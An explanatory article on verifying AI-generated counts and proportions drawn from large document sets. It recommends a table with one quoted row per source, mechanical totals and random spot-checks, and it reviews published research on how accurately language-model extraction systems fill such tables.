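# Checking AI-Made Counts with a Table of One Cited Row per Source

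## Why a count needs a different kind of evidence from a single fact

An aggregate claim describes a body of sources as a whole. It can be a count, a proportion, a ranking, or a sentence with "all" or "none" in it. Examples are "37 of 400 reviews complain about service" and "most trials name their funder". AI systems now make such claims after reading hundreds or thousands of documents, usually more than the person who asked could reread.

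An AI system normally supports a claim with a citation, which points to the passage behind it. This works well for a single fact. If the system writes that trial A names its funder, the reader can check the line on funding in the report of trial A and needs no other document. But the claim that most trials name their funder depends on every trial in the body of sources, including the ones that name no funder and that nobody would think to cite. The system could attach a hundred correct citations to that claim and still be wrong, because another three hundred trials might not name a funder.

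Suppose someone asks an AI system how often reports of medical trials name a funder. The system gathers 5,000 candidate reports, keeps the 400 that describe a trial of the right kind, and rejects the other 4,600. (For simplicity, each trial has exactly one report.) It finds a named funder in 208 of the 400 and writes that "a majority (52%)" of trials name their funder. That sentence doesn't show the reader the 192 trials where the system found no named funder, or the 4,600 reports it rejected.

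Retrieval-augmented generation, the most common design for question-answering systems, makes the problem worse. Software searches a collection for the passages that best match the question and gives a fixed number of them to the language model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, point out that this suits questions that need one good piece of evidence, while a count requires every piece. They define the correct answer as the union of the answers from every chunk of the collection, with duplicates merged. Leaving out a chunk can only shrink the union or leave it unchanged. So a system that reads the best eight passages will undercount whenever the answer is spread over more than eight, and later reasoning can't recover what it never read. A proportion can come out too high or too low, because the missing sources are left out of the denominator too.

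In *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) gave a small language model eight passages per question from papers about a type of solar cell. The model answered 40% to 67% of questions about a single named paper correctly with the two better search methods. When it had to count the papers that reported a given combination of materials, it got none right with any search method. For questions that needed many papers, the eight passages covered less than 5% of those papers.

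### The kinds of aggregate claim

Aggregate claims differ in how much evidence they need. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by logical form, and the table below applies that classification to the 400 trials.

| Kind | Example | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | "At least one trial names a charity as its funder" | One such trial | All 400 trials, none of which names a charity |
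| Universal | "Every trial names a funder" | All 400 trials | One trial that names none |
| Cardinal | "Exactly 208 trials name a funder" | All 400 trials: 208 that do and 192 that don't | A 209th trial that does, or a 193rd that doesn't |
| Proportional | "A majority of trials name a funder" | 201 trials that do, out of a known 400 | 200 trials that don't |
| Ordinal | "Government bodies are the most frequent kind of funder" | The totals for every kind of funder | Another kind with a higher total |

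A single citation can prove an existential claim or refute a universal one, but little else. Claims with "none" or "no" are also universal, so proving that "no trial names a tobacco company" requires checking all 400 trials. For a claim about a number, the evidence needed depends on the wording. "At least 100 trials name a funder" needs only 100 citations, but "exactly 100" needs evidence from every trial in the set.

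Citations to 201 trials would prove the majority claim only to a reader who already knows that there are 400 trials and not 500. That total is a separate claim about the body of sources, and none of the 201 citations supports it. "A majority" means more than half, but "many" and "commonly" have no agreed cut-off, so a claim that uses them can't be proved until someone supplies one.

A claim can combine these kinds. "In every country, at least two trials name a funder" is a universal claim that contains a cardinal one, and a single country where only one trial names a funder refutes it.

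### The remedy in outline

The remedy is a table with one row for every source. Building it starts with the source set, which is the documents the claim is about. Written inclusion criteria determine which documents belong in the set, and screening means applying those criteria to the candidates, which might narrow 5,000 reports to 400 trials. A schema lists the fields that each row must fill, with their types and permitted values. A codebook holds the definitions, such as when the field "names a funder" should be "yes".

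An AI system, the extractor, then reads each source and fills in that source's row. Each value in a row is called a cell and comes with a supporting quote, the passage of the source that serves as evidence for it. Ordinary code adds up the column to produce a mechanical count, as distinct from a number that a language model writes in a sentence. The count's provenance is a record of which rows went into it. Finally, a checker, either a person or a separate system, does a spot-check by drawing rows at random and comparing them with their sources.

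The table splits a claim about 400 trials into one claim per trial, plus a sum. A reader can check each claim against its source, like any other single fact. The reader doesn't have to check every row, because a random sample gives an estimate of how many are wrong, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

Systems that first build structured records and then query them do better on aggregate questions. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts documents into structured records when they first arrive and later translates each question into a formal query over those records. It substantially outperformed both ordinary retrieval and language models that read very long inputs, on two datasets the team made for the purpose and on one public benchmark. In the solar-cell test, Han and colleagues gave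 the same small model a database table of measured devices and let it write its own queries. Its score on counts rose from zero to 40% on older papers and 42% on newer ones.

For that last result, the researchers computed the correct answers from the same table that the model queried, so the test could not detect a record that misrepresented its paper. Even with the table treated as correct, the model got more than half of the counts wrong. A table makes a correct count possible, but a person or program still has to query it correctly.

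Zhu and colleagues are sceptical of turning text into tables. They argue that it is expensive, that the tables are often poor, and that a fixed schema cannot answer questions its designers did not foresee. The last objection is weaker when the table only has to support one claim, since the designer can write the schema for that claim. The other two still apply, and the quality of the rows has to be measured.

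### Where the parts come from

The parts of this design are older than language models. The row with its quotes comes from systematic reviews, in which medical researchers try to find every study on a question and combine the results. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) sets out the rules for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews. Reviewers fill in a form for each study, which supplies the data for the analysis and records where they came from. Much of the advice also applies to an AI extractor. Each question should have a fixed list of answers, including "not reported" and "cannot tell" where needed, so that no answer is left blank. Where an answer takes judgement, the reviewer copies out the source text it is based on. Reviewers count studies rather than reports, because a trial that appears in three articles would otherwise be counted three times.

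Codebooks come from content analysis, which sorts passages of text into categories and counts the passages in each. GAO's *Content Analysis*, a 1996 guide from the audit office of the US Congress, illustrates the method with an inquiry into alleged censorship at the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. The evaluators assigned each news story to one of four politically sensitive topics or to "other", and compared the totals for the European and Pacific editions. The guide requires categories that cover every case without overlapping, and a written manual that defines them for the coders. Such manuals can be large. The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has 20 major topics and 220 subtopics.

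The GAO guide warns that assigning a single label to a whole text is "almost always unreliable", which matters for any table with one row per document. The warning applies to a field such as "overall attitude to the treatment", but largely not to one such as "names a funder", where one passage can establish a "yes".

The spot-check comes from financial audit. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, accountants knew the merits of random sampling by 1933, when Lewis Carman published the first attempt to compute the risk that a sample misleads the auditor. In the late 1950s Kenneth Stringer began to study how Deloitte, Haskins & Sells could build statistical sampling into its audits. The justification is still economic. *Audit Sampling*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees the auditors of US public companies, allows some uncertainty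 where examining everything would cost more than the possible mistakes warrant.

In the same standard, the PCAOB cautions that an auditor who samples only recorded items cannot discover that others are missing. To find sales that a company never recorded, it suggests sampling the shipping documents. The same caution applies to the 400 trials. A checker can read a random sample of the 4,600 rejected reports, called an excluded-set sample, to estimate how many of them screening wrongly left out. Lawyers use the same method in document searches for litigation and call it an elusion test.

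### Four places where the 52% can go wrong

The majority in the example is only eight trials more than half, so an error in choosing the sources, defining the field, reading a source, or doing the arithmetic could remove it.

A count can change with the choice of sources, even when the data recorded for each source stays the same. In *Quality, scope and reporting standards of randomised controlled trials*, Clyne, Boland and colleagues (2020) did by hand roughly what the system in the example does. They screened 17,220 titles and abstracts, found 752 trials that had recruited at least 80% of their participants in the Republic of Ireland, and recorded how each was funded. Of these, 412 (55%) did not report a source of funding, so "most trials name their funder" is false. But among the 232 trials published between 2013 and 2018, only 81 (35%) did not report one, so the claim is true for that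 set. In the example, a much smaller change would make the claim false. If screening wrongly rejected 16 trials that name no funder, the true figure would be 208 out of 416, or exactly half. Those 16 would be about one in every 290 rejected reports.

The count depends on how the field is defined. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline on what a trial report should contain, ask for the sources of funding "and other support", with the supply of drugs as their example. A report that thanks a company for the tablets but mentions no money could therefore be counted as naming its funder or not. If eight of the 208 trials are like that, a strict definition lowers the count to 200, which is no longer a majority. Three of the Irish trials stated that they had no funding, which disclosed their finances without naming a funder, and Clyne and colleagues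 gave them a separate category. Li and colleagues recommend asking what the article reported rather than what the study did. This separates "names a funder" from "had a funder", since many trials presumably had a funder but did not report it.

Even with a good definition, the extractor can misread a source. It might overlook a funding note printed after the references, or mistake the authors' employer for the sponsor. Correcting eight wrong "yes" cells, 2% of the rows, would be enough to remove the majority if there were no wrong "no" cells. If eight wrong "no" cells offset them, the total is right although 16 rows are wrong. A wrong "no" is also harder to catch because there is no passage to quote, so the checker has to read the whole report. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found that even minor errors in extracted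 records grew when totals were computed from those records, though the records held statistical results, which are much harder to extract than a funder's name.

Arithmetic errors are more common than one might expect, even in careful work. The text of the Irish study gives the number of drug trials as 556, or 47% of the total, but the accompanying table gives 356, which is 47% of 752. The abstract reports 17,560 screened titles, while the results section reports 17,220. These look like slips in copying figures into prose, and a language model that writes its own totals can make the same kind of mistake. Counting with code prevents it, provided that the code also inserts the number into the sentence.

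## How the table is built from the sources

Published systems that build tables from documents share most of their parts. They differ mainly in how much they extract before anyone asks a question, which largely determines their cost and which questions they can answer.

### From schema to row

Each field in the schema has a name, a data type and a plain-language description. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* that the description works as an instruction to the model. In their demonstration of extracting data from car recall notices, they described the field "manufacturer" as the name of the company recalling the vehicles, and the model returned "Ford Motor Company (Ford)". If another row said only "Ford", code would count two manufacturers, so the description has to say which form to use.

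A person can write the schema, or a language model can predict one from sample documents and questions. Prediction saves work, but it can also determine what a field means without anyone noticing.

The extractor reads each report separately and returns a record, which code turns into a row. This keeps the details of one trial out of another trial's row and allows many reports to be processed in parallel.

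The prompt should ask only about the report being read and leave out the question about the whole set. *SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a request for the second poem about the Great Wall of China in a collection. Suppose the first part of the collection contains one such poem and the next part contains two. An extractor given the full request finds no "second poem" in the first part, then picks the second one in the next part, which is the third overall.

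The schema also needs a value for missing information. Megahed and colleagues write that if a maintenance report lists an overheated motor but gives no cause, the model should record the cause as unknown and not assume that the cooling failed. Joshi and colleagues found that models may invent a plausible value when the text has none, because the output format pushes them to fill every field. Their system, SLIDERS, cuts long documents into chunks and asks the model whether each chunk contains relevant evidence before extracting anything from it. The first version of their paper, *Contexts are Never Long Enough*, reports a check of this filter on 20 questions that SLIDERS had answered wrongly. The filter had rejected 282 of 516 chunks, and only one rejection was a mistake.

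### Checking the values and the quotes

Code can check that each value has the right type, such as a number for a sum of money, but not whether it is in the right unit. In S-RAG, the structured-records system of Koshorek and colleagues, a predicted schema described one field as the company's capital expenditure without specifying a unit. The extractor recorded two values as 1, but one stood for a million and the other for a billion. Both pass the type check, but any total or ranking that uses them is wrong.

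The usual fix is to state a standard form in the field's description, with examples, so that "1M", "1,000,000" and "one million" all become 1000000. In SLIDERS, Joshi and colleagues also give each field a unit, a scale such as thousands, and a rule for converting values.

SLIDERS stores each value with the passage it came from and a short rationale connecting the two, while S-RAG stores values without quotes. Since a language model can garble or invent a quote, code should search for the quote in the source text, after making spaces, line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks uniform in both. Quotes from tables may still fail to match, because a model may put vertical bars between figures where the document has only spaces. When the search fails, the code can send the cell back to the extractor or to a person.

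A match proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the value. In a worked example from Joshi and colleagues, the question is how much a company called BioLargo has in accounts payable. One page of the company's filing lists $1,740 thousand for "accounts payable and accrued expenses", and another lists $1,663 thousand for accounts payable alone. A quote of either figure would pass a string match, but only $1,663 thousand answers the question.

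The row below is a complete one for the running example, from an invented trial. The database stores it as a single line, but here each cell is on its own line, next to its quote.

| Field | Type or permitted values | Value | Supporting quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial ID | Text, assigned by code | T-137 | None needed |
| Names a funder | Yes, no | Yes | "The Norland Research Council funded this trial with a grant of €1.2M." |
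| Funder | Text, full name | Norland Research Council | "The Norland Research Council funded this trial" |
| Kind of funder | Government, charity, company, other, not reported | Government | "The Council, an agency of the health ministry, had no role in the analysis." |
| Size of grant | Whole number of euros, or not reported | 1200000 | "a grant of €1.2M" |
| Supplier of the drug | Text, or not reported | Not reported | None |

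The last cell has no quote, so a string match can't test it. "Not reported" is still more informative than a blank, which could also mean that the extraction failed.

### S-RAG: a table built in advance

S-RAG builds its table when the documents arrive. GPT-4o proposes a schema and refines it over four rounds, using 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions. Koshorek and colleagues exclude lists and nested fields so that everything fits into one table. A language model then fills in a record for each document, code checks the data types, and the records go into a database that can be searched with SQL, the standard database query language.

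A model translates each question into SQL. It sees the question, the schema and a summary of each column, which gives the mean, minimum and maximum for numbers or the list of distinct values for text. It needs the summary because a query must use the same words as the table. If someone asks about "publicly funded" trials and the table lists them as "government", a query for "publicly funded" returns zero. For the majority claim, the query could be `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM trials WHERE names_funder = 'yes'`. The database runs it, and a model uses the result to write the answer.

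Koshorek and colleagues built two datasets to test the system. Hotels has 350 invented hotel pages and 193 questions, such as one about the availability of the hotel with the most reviews. They generated the records first and had a language model write the pages from them, so they knew the right answers. World Cup has 22 Wikipedia pages, one for each football World Cup from 1930 to 2022, and more than 80 questions. They removed the main summary table from each page to make the task harder. They also used 50 aggregate questions from FinanceBench, a public test on company filings. The table shows the share of answers that a judging model marked correct.

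| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench (50 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, 40 passages | 33% | 68% | 60% |
| Long context, as many documents as fit | 47% | 44% | 4% |
| OpenAI's file-search service | 18% | 57% | 59% |
| S-RAG, predicted schema | 52% | 77% | 23% |
| S-RAG, hand-made schema | 90% | 86% | 73% |

The schema affected the results more than anything else. With a hand-made schema, S-RAG had the best score on all three tests, although the retrieval and long-context systems used a stronger reasoning model, o3. With a predicted schema, it did far worse than ordinary retrieval on the financial filings because the schema lacked fields or described them too vaguely. Making a good schema by hand took only a few hours, which seems reasonable for a claim that matters.

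Hotels is the most informative of the three tests, because o3 could answer 71% of the World Cup questions without seeing any documents, but only 5% of the Hotels questions. Hotels also favours S-RAG somewhat, because each page began as a record with fixed fields. Koshorek and colleagues also never gave the long-context system all the text. They cut each document to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and added documents until the model's input was full.

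For one World Cup question, the correct answer was an average of 123.64 goals per tournament. Ordinary retrieval found 13 of the 22 tournaments and gave 133.8. The long-context system had room for only eight and gave 119.25. The arithmetic was sensible in both cases, but the data were incomplete. S-RAG used all 22 tournaments and gave the correct average.

### Why retrieval caps the count

Zhu and colleagues express the limit of ordinary retrieval as a formula. In simplified notation, let c₁ to cₖ be the top k passages that the search returns, and let A(c) be the set of matching items that the model finds in passage c. Then

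count = |A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … ∪ A(cₖ)|

where ∪ merges the sets and removes duplicates, and the bars stand for the number of items that remain. The merged set can't have more items than the k separate sets have in total. In the running example, every passage comes from one report, so each set contains at most one trial and the count can't exceed k. To find all 208 trials that name a funder, a system would need at least 208 passages, and even that would be enough only if the search never returned two passages from the same trial or one that was irrelevant.

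Raising k can make counts less accurate, as Zhu and colleagues found with AGGBench, their benchmark for this kind of question. It has 362 questions about 45 research papers, such as how many datasets researchers use for a certain kind of question answering. A model labelled every pair of question and passage, and people checked the pairs it had not ruled out. On the 45 papers alone, going from 5 to 50 passages raised the share of relevant passages found from 4% to only 7%, while the average error grew from 0.46 to 1.86 times the true count. An undercount cannot be off by more than the true count, so some answers must have been large overcounts, presumably because the model counted irrelevant material.

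The full benchmark mixes the papers with unrelated documents, so only about 1% of its 16,294 passages are relevant. Zhu and colleagues also built a system, DFA, which has no fixed table. It narrows the collection with keyword filters, keeps the discarded passages in case a filter was too strict, and uses a model to check the passages that remain. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, DFA found 21% of the relevant passages, compared with 9% for the next best system. Yet its counts were off by 3.2 items on average, while ordinary retrieval was off by only 2.3 despite finding less than 1% of the relevant passages. More than half of the questions have a true answer of five or less, so a low guess is often close. A small error on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system found the sources.

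Zhu and colleagues illustrate their objection to fixed schemas with the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" HippoRAG, which turns the text into a graph in advance, missed relevant evidence because its graph had no place for that concept. A table without a field for the domain would also fail until someone added the field and had the extractor reread every paper. DFA searched for words such as "legal" and "law", adjusted the search, and got the count right. The benchmark provides no direct evidence about a table with one row per document, because the structured systems in its main comparison build graphs.

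### Three designs from 2026

Newer systems reduce this rigidity by choosing the fields after they receive a question. SLIDERS designs a schema for the first question about a collection and adds fields that related questions might need. It then extracts data from the whole collection once and reuses the table for later questions. It may fail to answer a later question that needs a missing field.

Because SLIDERS reads documents in chunks, one source can produce many rows. It extracted 685 rows from the quarterly reports of 100 companies, while the correct table had 105. To reduce the excess, it groups rows that share a key, such as the company and the year. A model then writes SQL to remove duplicates, combine partial rows and choose between conflicting values. Accuracy on the company reports fell from 55% to 36% without this step. Even with it, Joshi and colleagues found that only about half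 of the final rows were correct, because the system kept several rows for 16 companies whose names it had failed to standardise. Each surplus row would count the same source again. The trial table can avoid most of this duplication if code assigns the trial ID before extraction, since every chunk then has the ID of its report.

SLIDERS still did much better than its competitors, scoring 79% on 100 Wikipedia articles about celebrities, against 60% for the best alternative. On the company reports, the alternative reached 29%. But Joshi and colleagues judged SLIDERS too unreliable to answer such questions without a person, and suggested that reviewers first use the stored passages to correct the table.

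They put the cost at $13.10 for 22 questions about the celebrities and $34.63 for 25 questions about the companies. They estimate that GPT-4.1 with an unlimited input size would cost $171.60 and $1,800. These estimates appear to assume that the model rereads the whole collection for every question, at $7.80 and $72 per question. So for a single question about the celebrities, one full reading would be cheaper than the table, if a model could take in that much text. The table saves money when it is reused or when, as with the company reports, the collection is so large that even one reading costs more than the table.

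In *Scalable RAG*, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) let an agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools) build named sets of documents by searching for text patterns. Their system, ScalableRAG, extracts nothing in advance. For the trials, the agent might search for "funded by" or "grant from", save the matching reports as one set and the rest as another, read a few of the rest, and widen the pattern. It can also pull numbers and dates out of a set and have code add them up.

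On the 350 hotel pages, ScalableRAG scored 56%, or 62% with a light index, while S-RAG with a predicted schema scored 47%. Hasson and colleagues did not test S-RAG with a hand-made schema, which had scored 90% on the same dataset with a different judging model. On a 50-hotel version, removing the named sets cut ScalableRAG's score from 72% to 38%, so the gain came from keeping the sets, not from the pattern searches alone.

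The sets are exact only in that each contains every document that matches the pattern. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not capture what the question means. For example, both patterns above would miss a report that says "the Norland Research Council paid for this work." An extractor that reads the whole report is more likely to catch it.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes the third design, R3CON, which builds a new representation of the documents for every question. A model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then does so again, this time given the other documents' summaries. It then chooses a schema, which need not be a flat table, and parses each document separately according to that schema. Finally, an agent writes code to work out the answer.

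The summaries help when a document lacks a fact that another document supplies. In Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, and only the captain's log shows that the dead man is the captain. An extractor that sees only the newspaper can't fill in the victim's name. Medical trial reports rarely depend on each other like this for the funder's name, although a report may refer to an earlier publication for its funding details.

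On CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions can draw on hundreds of documents, R3CON scored 71% with a small open model, while the next best system using that model scored 51%. R3CON's score fell to 63% without the structured data and to 53% without the summaries. Much of the gain therefore came from reading every document with the question in mind, before the table was built.

| System | Extracted in advance | Done for each question | Reported cost |
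|---|---|---|---|
| S-RAG | One record per document | An SQL query | A few hours to make a good schema by hand, plus a model's reading of every document |
| SLIDERS | Nothing before the first question, then a reusable table | SQL queries on that table | About 16 minutes to build the table for 100 Wikipedia articles, then about 25 seconds per question |
| ScalableRAG | Nothing, or a light index | Pattern searches, named sets and calculations | Under 20 minutes to index 5 million documents, then 13 to 16 seconds per question |
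| R3CON | Nothing | Two rounds of summaries, a schema, parsing and code | $439 for the CorpusQA test |

The ScalableRAG times come from ordinary factual questions, not counts, and Hasson and colleagues don't claim that ScalableRAG costs less per question than other agents. Building a table on demand can also take less computing than R3CON suggests. In *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to produce tables with standardised units for each question. On financial documents, the larger of their two models did slightly better than GPT-4o and was two to four times faster.

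### The case for doing without a table

A model that reads all the sources at once needs no schema, has no duplicate rows to merge, and can use facts that no field would have captured. When the documents fit into its input, it can be nearly as accurate as a table. On Loong, a benchmark with about 11 documents per question, GPT-4.1 scored 77% this way, and the table-based SLIDERS scored 79%. Joshi and colleagues found that direct reading did better than SLIDERS on a group of short Chinese legal documents in Loong.

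Direct reading did worse when an answer depended on many small judgements. In Oolong, an aggregation benchmark, a model must classify many items and then combine the results, much like deciding trial by trial whether a report names a funder. GPT-4.1 scored 46% and SLIDERS scored 65%, although the whole text fitted into GPT-4.1's input. Even with a table, SLIDERS scored only 60% on the counting questions, compared with at least 80% on the other types.

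Agents that search freely have a stronger case, because they can change their approach as they learn what the documents contain. Their results seem to depend heavily on the model. With the small model that R3CON used, two agents that could write their own code scored only 24% and 27% on CorpusQA. Theologitis and colleagues also put the documents in a folder and gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 70%, about the same as R3CON, but cost $1,625, 3.7 times as much. Agents with stronger models could well overtake R3CON. Most of the other comparisons in this section used models from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy advantage of a fixed table may be smaller now.

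The total in an aggregate claim also has to be checkable. If an agent reports that 208 of 400 trials name a funder but doesn't record its decision on each trial, a checker has no rows to sample and would have to repeat the work. ScalableRAG keeps part of this record, so a checker could draw reports at random from both the matching and non-matching sets. Claude Code could keep a full record if the user asked it to save a row and a quote for every report it read.

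## How accurate AI-extracted rows are

Most measurements of extraction accuracy come from systematic reviews, because reviewers already fill in such tables by hand and can compare the AI's rows with their own. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods in six ongoing reviews. In the first, Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the second, people did all the work. The reviews yielded 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, and the adjudicators didn't know which method had produced each value.

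| Measure | Claude, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the existing items that the method found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the recorded values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Missed items were the most common error with both methods. Almost everything in the tables was right, but each method left out more than one item in ten. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

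These scores measure a model and a person working together. Claude's rows were presumably worse before anyone verified them, and a pipeline that only spot-checks its rows counts mostly unverified ones. Each study supplied about 148 elements, so even the verified rows contained nearly four major errors per study on average.

The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of the elements. If one method is right 91% of the time and the other 89%, both are right at least 80% of the time (91 + 89 − 100), and they would agree at least that often if each element had only one right answer. So, assuming the figures cover the same elements, the adjudicators must sometimes have accepted two answers that did not match. Some disagreements between an AI and a person are therefore not errors, which makes every accuracy figure below harder to interpret.

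### Missing values usually outnumber wrong ones

Researchers often split accuracy into two measures. Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall is the share of the values in the source that the extractor found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An extractor with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76 has an F1 of about 0.84. F1 alone doesn't show whether precision or recall is low, and the difference matters a good deal for a count.

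Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) measured precision and recall on 58 reports of medical trials in *What level of automation is "good enough"?* In April 2025 they tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, which are now old models. With a general prompt, precision on statistical results was 86% to 94%, but recall was 21% to 45%. Prompts that named the outcomes to look for raised recall to between 38% and 76%. Asking a model to review its own work against the document helped much less, adding under two percentage points on average across all types of data.

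Missing fields made up 87.8% of the errors that Li, Mathrani and Susnjak recorded, and wrong values made up 10.3%. The wrong values were often real numbers from the wrong place. One model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17, and another answer gave the percentage of men in the whole trial instead of in one group.

Later or better-supervised systems miss less, but they still tend to omit facts more often than they get them wrong. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme that checked 51,352 data points, with experts overseeing the AI. Median accuracy was 100% and median completeness was 92%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data, or non-significant findings. A table that loses non-significant findings will make treatments look more successful than they were. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026),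 a dataset of facts extracted from hospital discharge summaries, manual validation found 231 omissions and 157 wrong attributes, such as a wrong dosage.

One recent test doesn't fit this pattern. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used the review platform Nested Knowledge to extract data on the economic burden of pancreatic cancer. On average, 73% of the values were correct, 13% were wrong, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. The model invented nothing, yet a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. Each cost applies to a specific currency, year and patient group, so a model can easily extract a real number that is for the wrong one.

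A second AI system may not fix omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that models checking AI-written clinical notes detect wrong statements better than missing ones.

### Facts that have to stay together

A cell can also be wrong because the extractor attached a correct value to the wrong thing. Tan and D'Souza designed their test around this problem. They gave 52 papers from five research fields to GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL, and asked first for single facts, then for combinations of facts.

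The two models extracted single facts moderately well, with average F1 scores of 0.72 for a study's country and 0.70 for its sample size, but only 0.35 for the population studied. When they had to give the population together with the country or the sample size, the average fell to 0.24. Both models scored 0.00 on the hardest task, which required six parts at once: the source paper, the two variables, the statistical method, the conditions and the size of the effect.

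In tasks that asked for pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers had the right pair but swapped the cause-like variable with the outcome. In a narrower group of tasks, 21.6% of the wrong answers combined a real pair with the method, result or conditions of a different analysis in the same paper. This happened most often when a paper reused its variables in several tables.

Recall on the hardest task was also lower for papers with many results, averaging 0.45 for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. These figures are hard to reconcile with an F1 of zero on the same task, so they presumably come from a looser way of matching answers. The drop is still believable because it agrees with what the two-year programme found about dense studies.

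Tan and D'Souza also asked the models to count the papers in each field with a sample of more than 100. The models got this count right in only 20% of cases, although the F1 for the underlying sample sizes was 0.66. Part of this failure came from counting rather than from the rows, because the researchers did not let the models run code. Counting mechanically would have removed that source of error, but it would not have supplied the sample sizes that the models missed. A count over ten papers is exact only if all ten are placed on the correct side of 100, or if two errors cancel.

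The models generally did better when they read one paper at a time, as a row-by-row table requires, than when they saw all of a field's papers together. Qwen3-VL's average across all tasks rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and GPT-5.2's rose from 0.24 to 0.28. But GPT-5.2 did better on single facts about the study setting when it saw all the papers together (0.66 against 0.50).

How the AI groups facts can even change the number of rows. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on cold spray, a way of coating surfaces with metal powder, checked the AI's extractions against 80 hand-labelled experiments. The fields of the extracted experiments were 94.55% accurate on average. Yet for one article the model put strength and hardness measurements in separate records and so reported twelve "experiments". From another it extracted two results that summarised someone else's experiments. A count of the rows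 would have been wrong even though nearly all the values were real.

### Errors and differences of interpretation

Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025, *Hallucination vs interpretation*) tried to separate real errors from defensible disagreements. They took a published review of AI in medical education and had GPT-4o answer the review's 17 questions about each of its 187 papers, filling 3,179 cells. The AI and the original human reviewers disagreed on 769 cells (24.2%). In 330 of those, both answers were complete and justifiable. In another 253, one answer was less detailed or fell in a neighbouring category.

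Serious inaccuracies were rarer. Long and colleagues attributed 48 to the AI (1.51% of all cells) and 139 to the people (4.37%). The AI's errors were omissions and misclassifications, and it never claimed that a paper contained something that was absent. The people tended to assign a category that did not apply. If that holds elsewhere, tables made by people and by an AI will err in opposite directions on the same question.

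The true error rate is probably higher than 1.51%. The team looked for errors only where the AI and the people disagreed, so the check would miss any error both made. The team used another language model to compare the answers with the papers. They also kept adjusting the prompts until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, and did not hold back any papers for a fresh test.

Their comparison between people is more convincing. When two sets of people answered five of the questions for 30 papers, they disagreed about as often as the AI and the people did, and on the same questions. Answers were consistent about a paper's aims but not about its rationale for using AI. Someone has to define a field like that more precisely, because a better extractor can't fix it.

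Omissions pose the same difficulty, because a value counts as missing only if it should have been there. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, changing the standard for what was reportable raised the share of clinical notes with a problem from 27.8% to 96.5%.

### Running the extractor again

An easy way to look for errors is to run the extraction twice and compare the results. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues did this in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (2025), with articles from seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences. Elicit is a commercial tool that fills in a table from research papers and attaches quotes.

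They first wrote prompts for 90 fields and revised each one up to five times to get at least seven of eight articles right. Seventy fields reached that mark, but only 48 of those 70 reached it again on eight new articles per review. A prompt's score on the articles used to write it therefore overstates its accuracy, so anyone building a table should test the prompts on new sources.

When a second person repeated the extraction from a different account, with the same files and prompts, about 90% of the values agreed. Accuracy was about 87% in the first run and 86% in the second. Of the 536 values compared, roughly 72 were wrong in the first run, and the second run corrected only ten of them. Most of the errors recurred, so agreement between runs of the same system mostly measures its consistency.

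Running a different system seems to work better than repeating runs of the same one. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, gave the same 30 articles to Elicit and to ChatGPT with GPT-4o. In 20 of 90 cells, at least one tool failed to extract all the relevant data correctly. In 16 of those, the other tool was right, so comparing the two would have exposed the problem. The other four cells, where both failed, all involved tables. The sample is small and the tools date from July 2024, but the difference from the repeated runs is large.

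Repetition is also useful for testing the codebook. Long and colleagues found that most of the questions a model answered differently from one run to the next were ones on which it also disagreed with people. Two runs on a small sample can therefore show which definitions are vague before anyone builds the full table.

### What the changing quotes mean

In the two runs that Lagisz and colleagues compared, 90% of the values matched but only 46% of the supporting quotes did. The 46% measures agreement between the runs, not accuracy, because the researchers did not measure how many quotes supported their values. Two different quotes can both be good evidence, since a paper may state the same fact in its abstract and in its methods section. Quotes can also differ because one run copied a longer passage.

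A quote is only one possible piece of evidence for a cell, and running the tool again may not return it. The pipeline therefore has to save the quote with the value when it first extracts them. If someone reruns the extraction later, the checker's approval of the earlier quote does not carry over to the new one.

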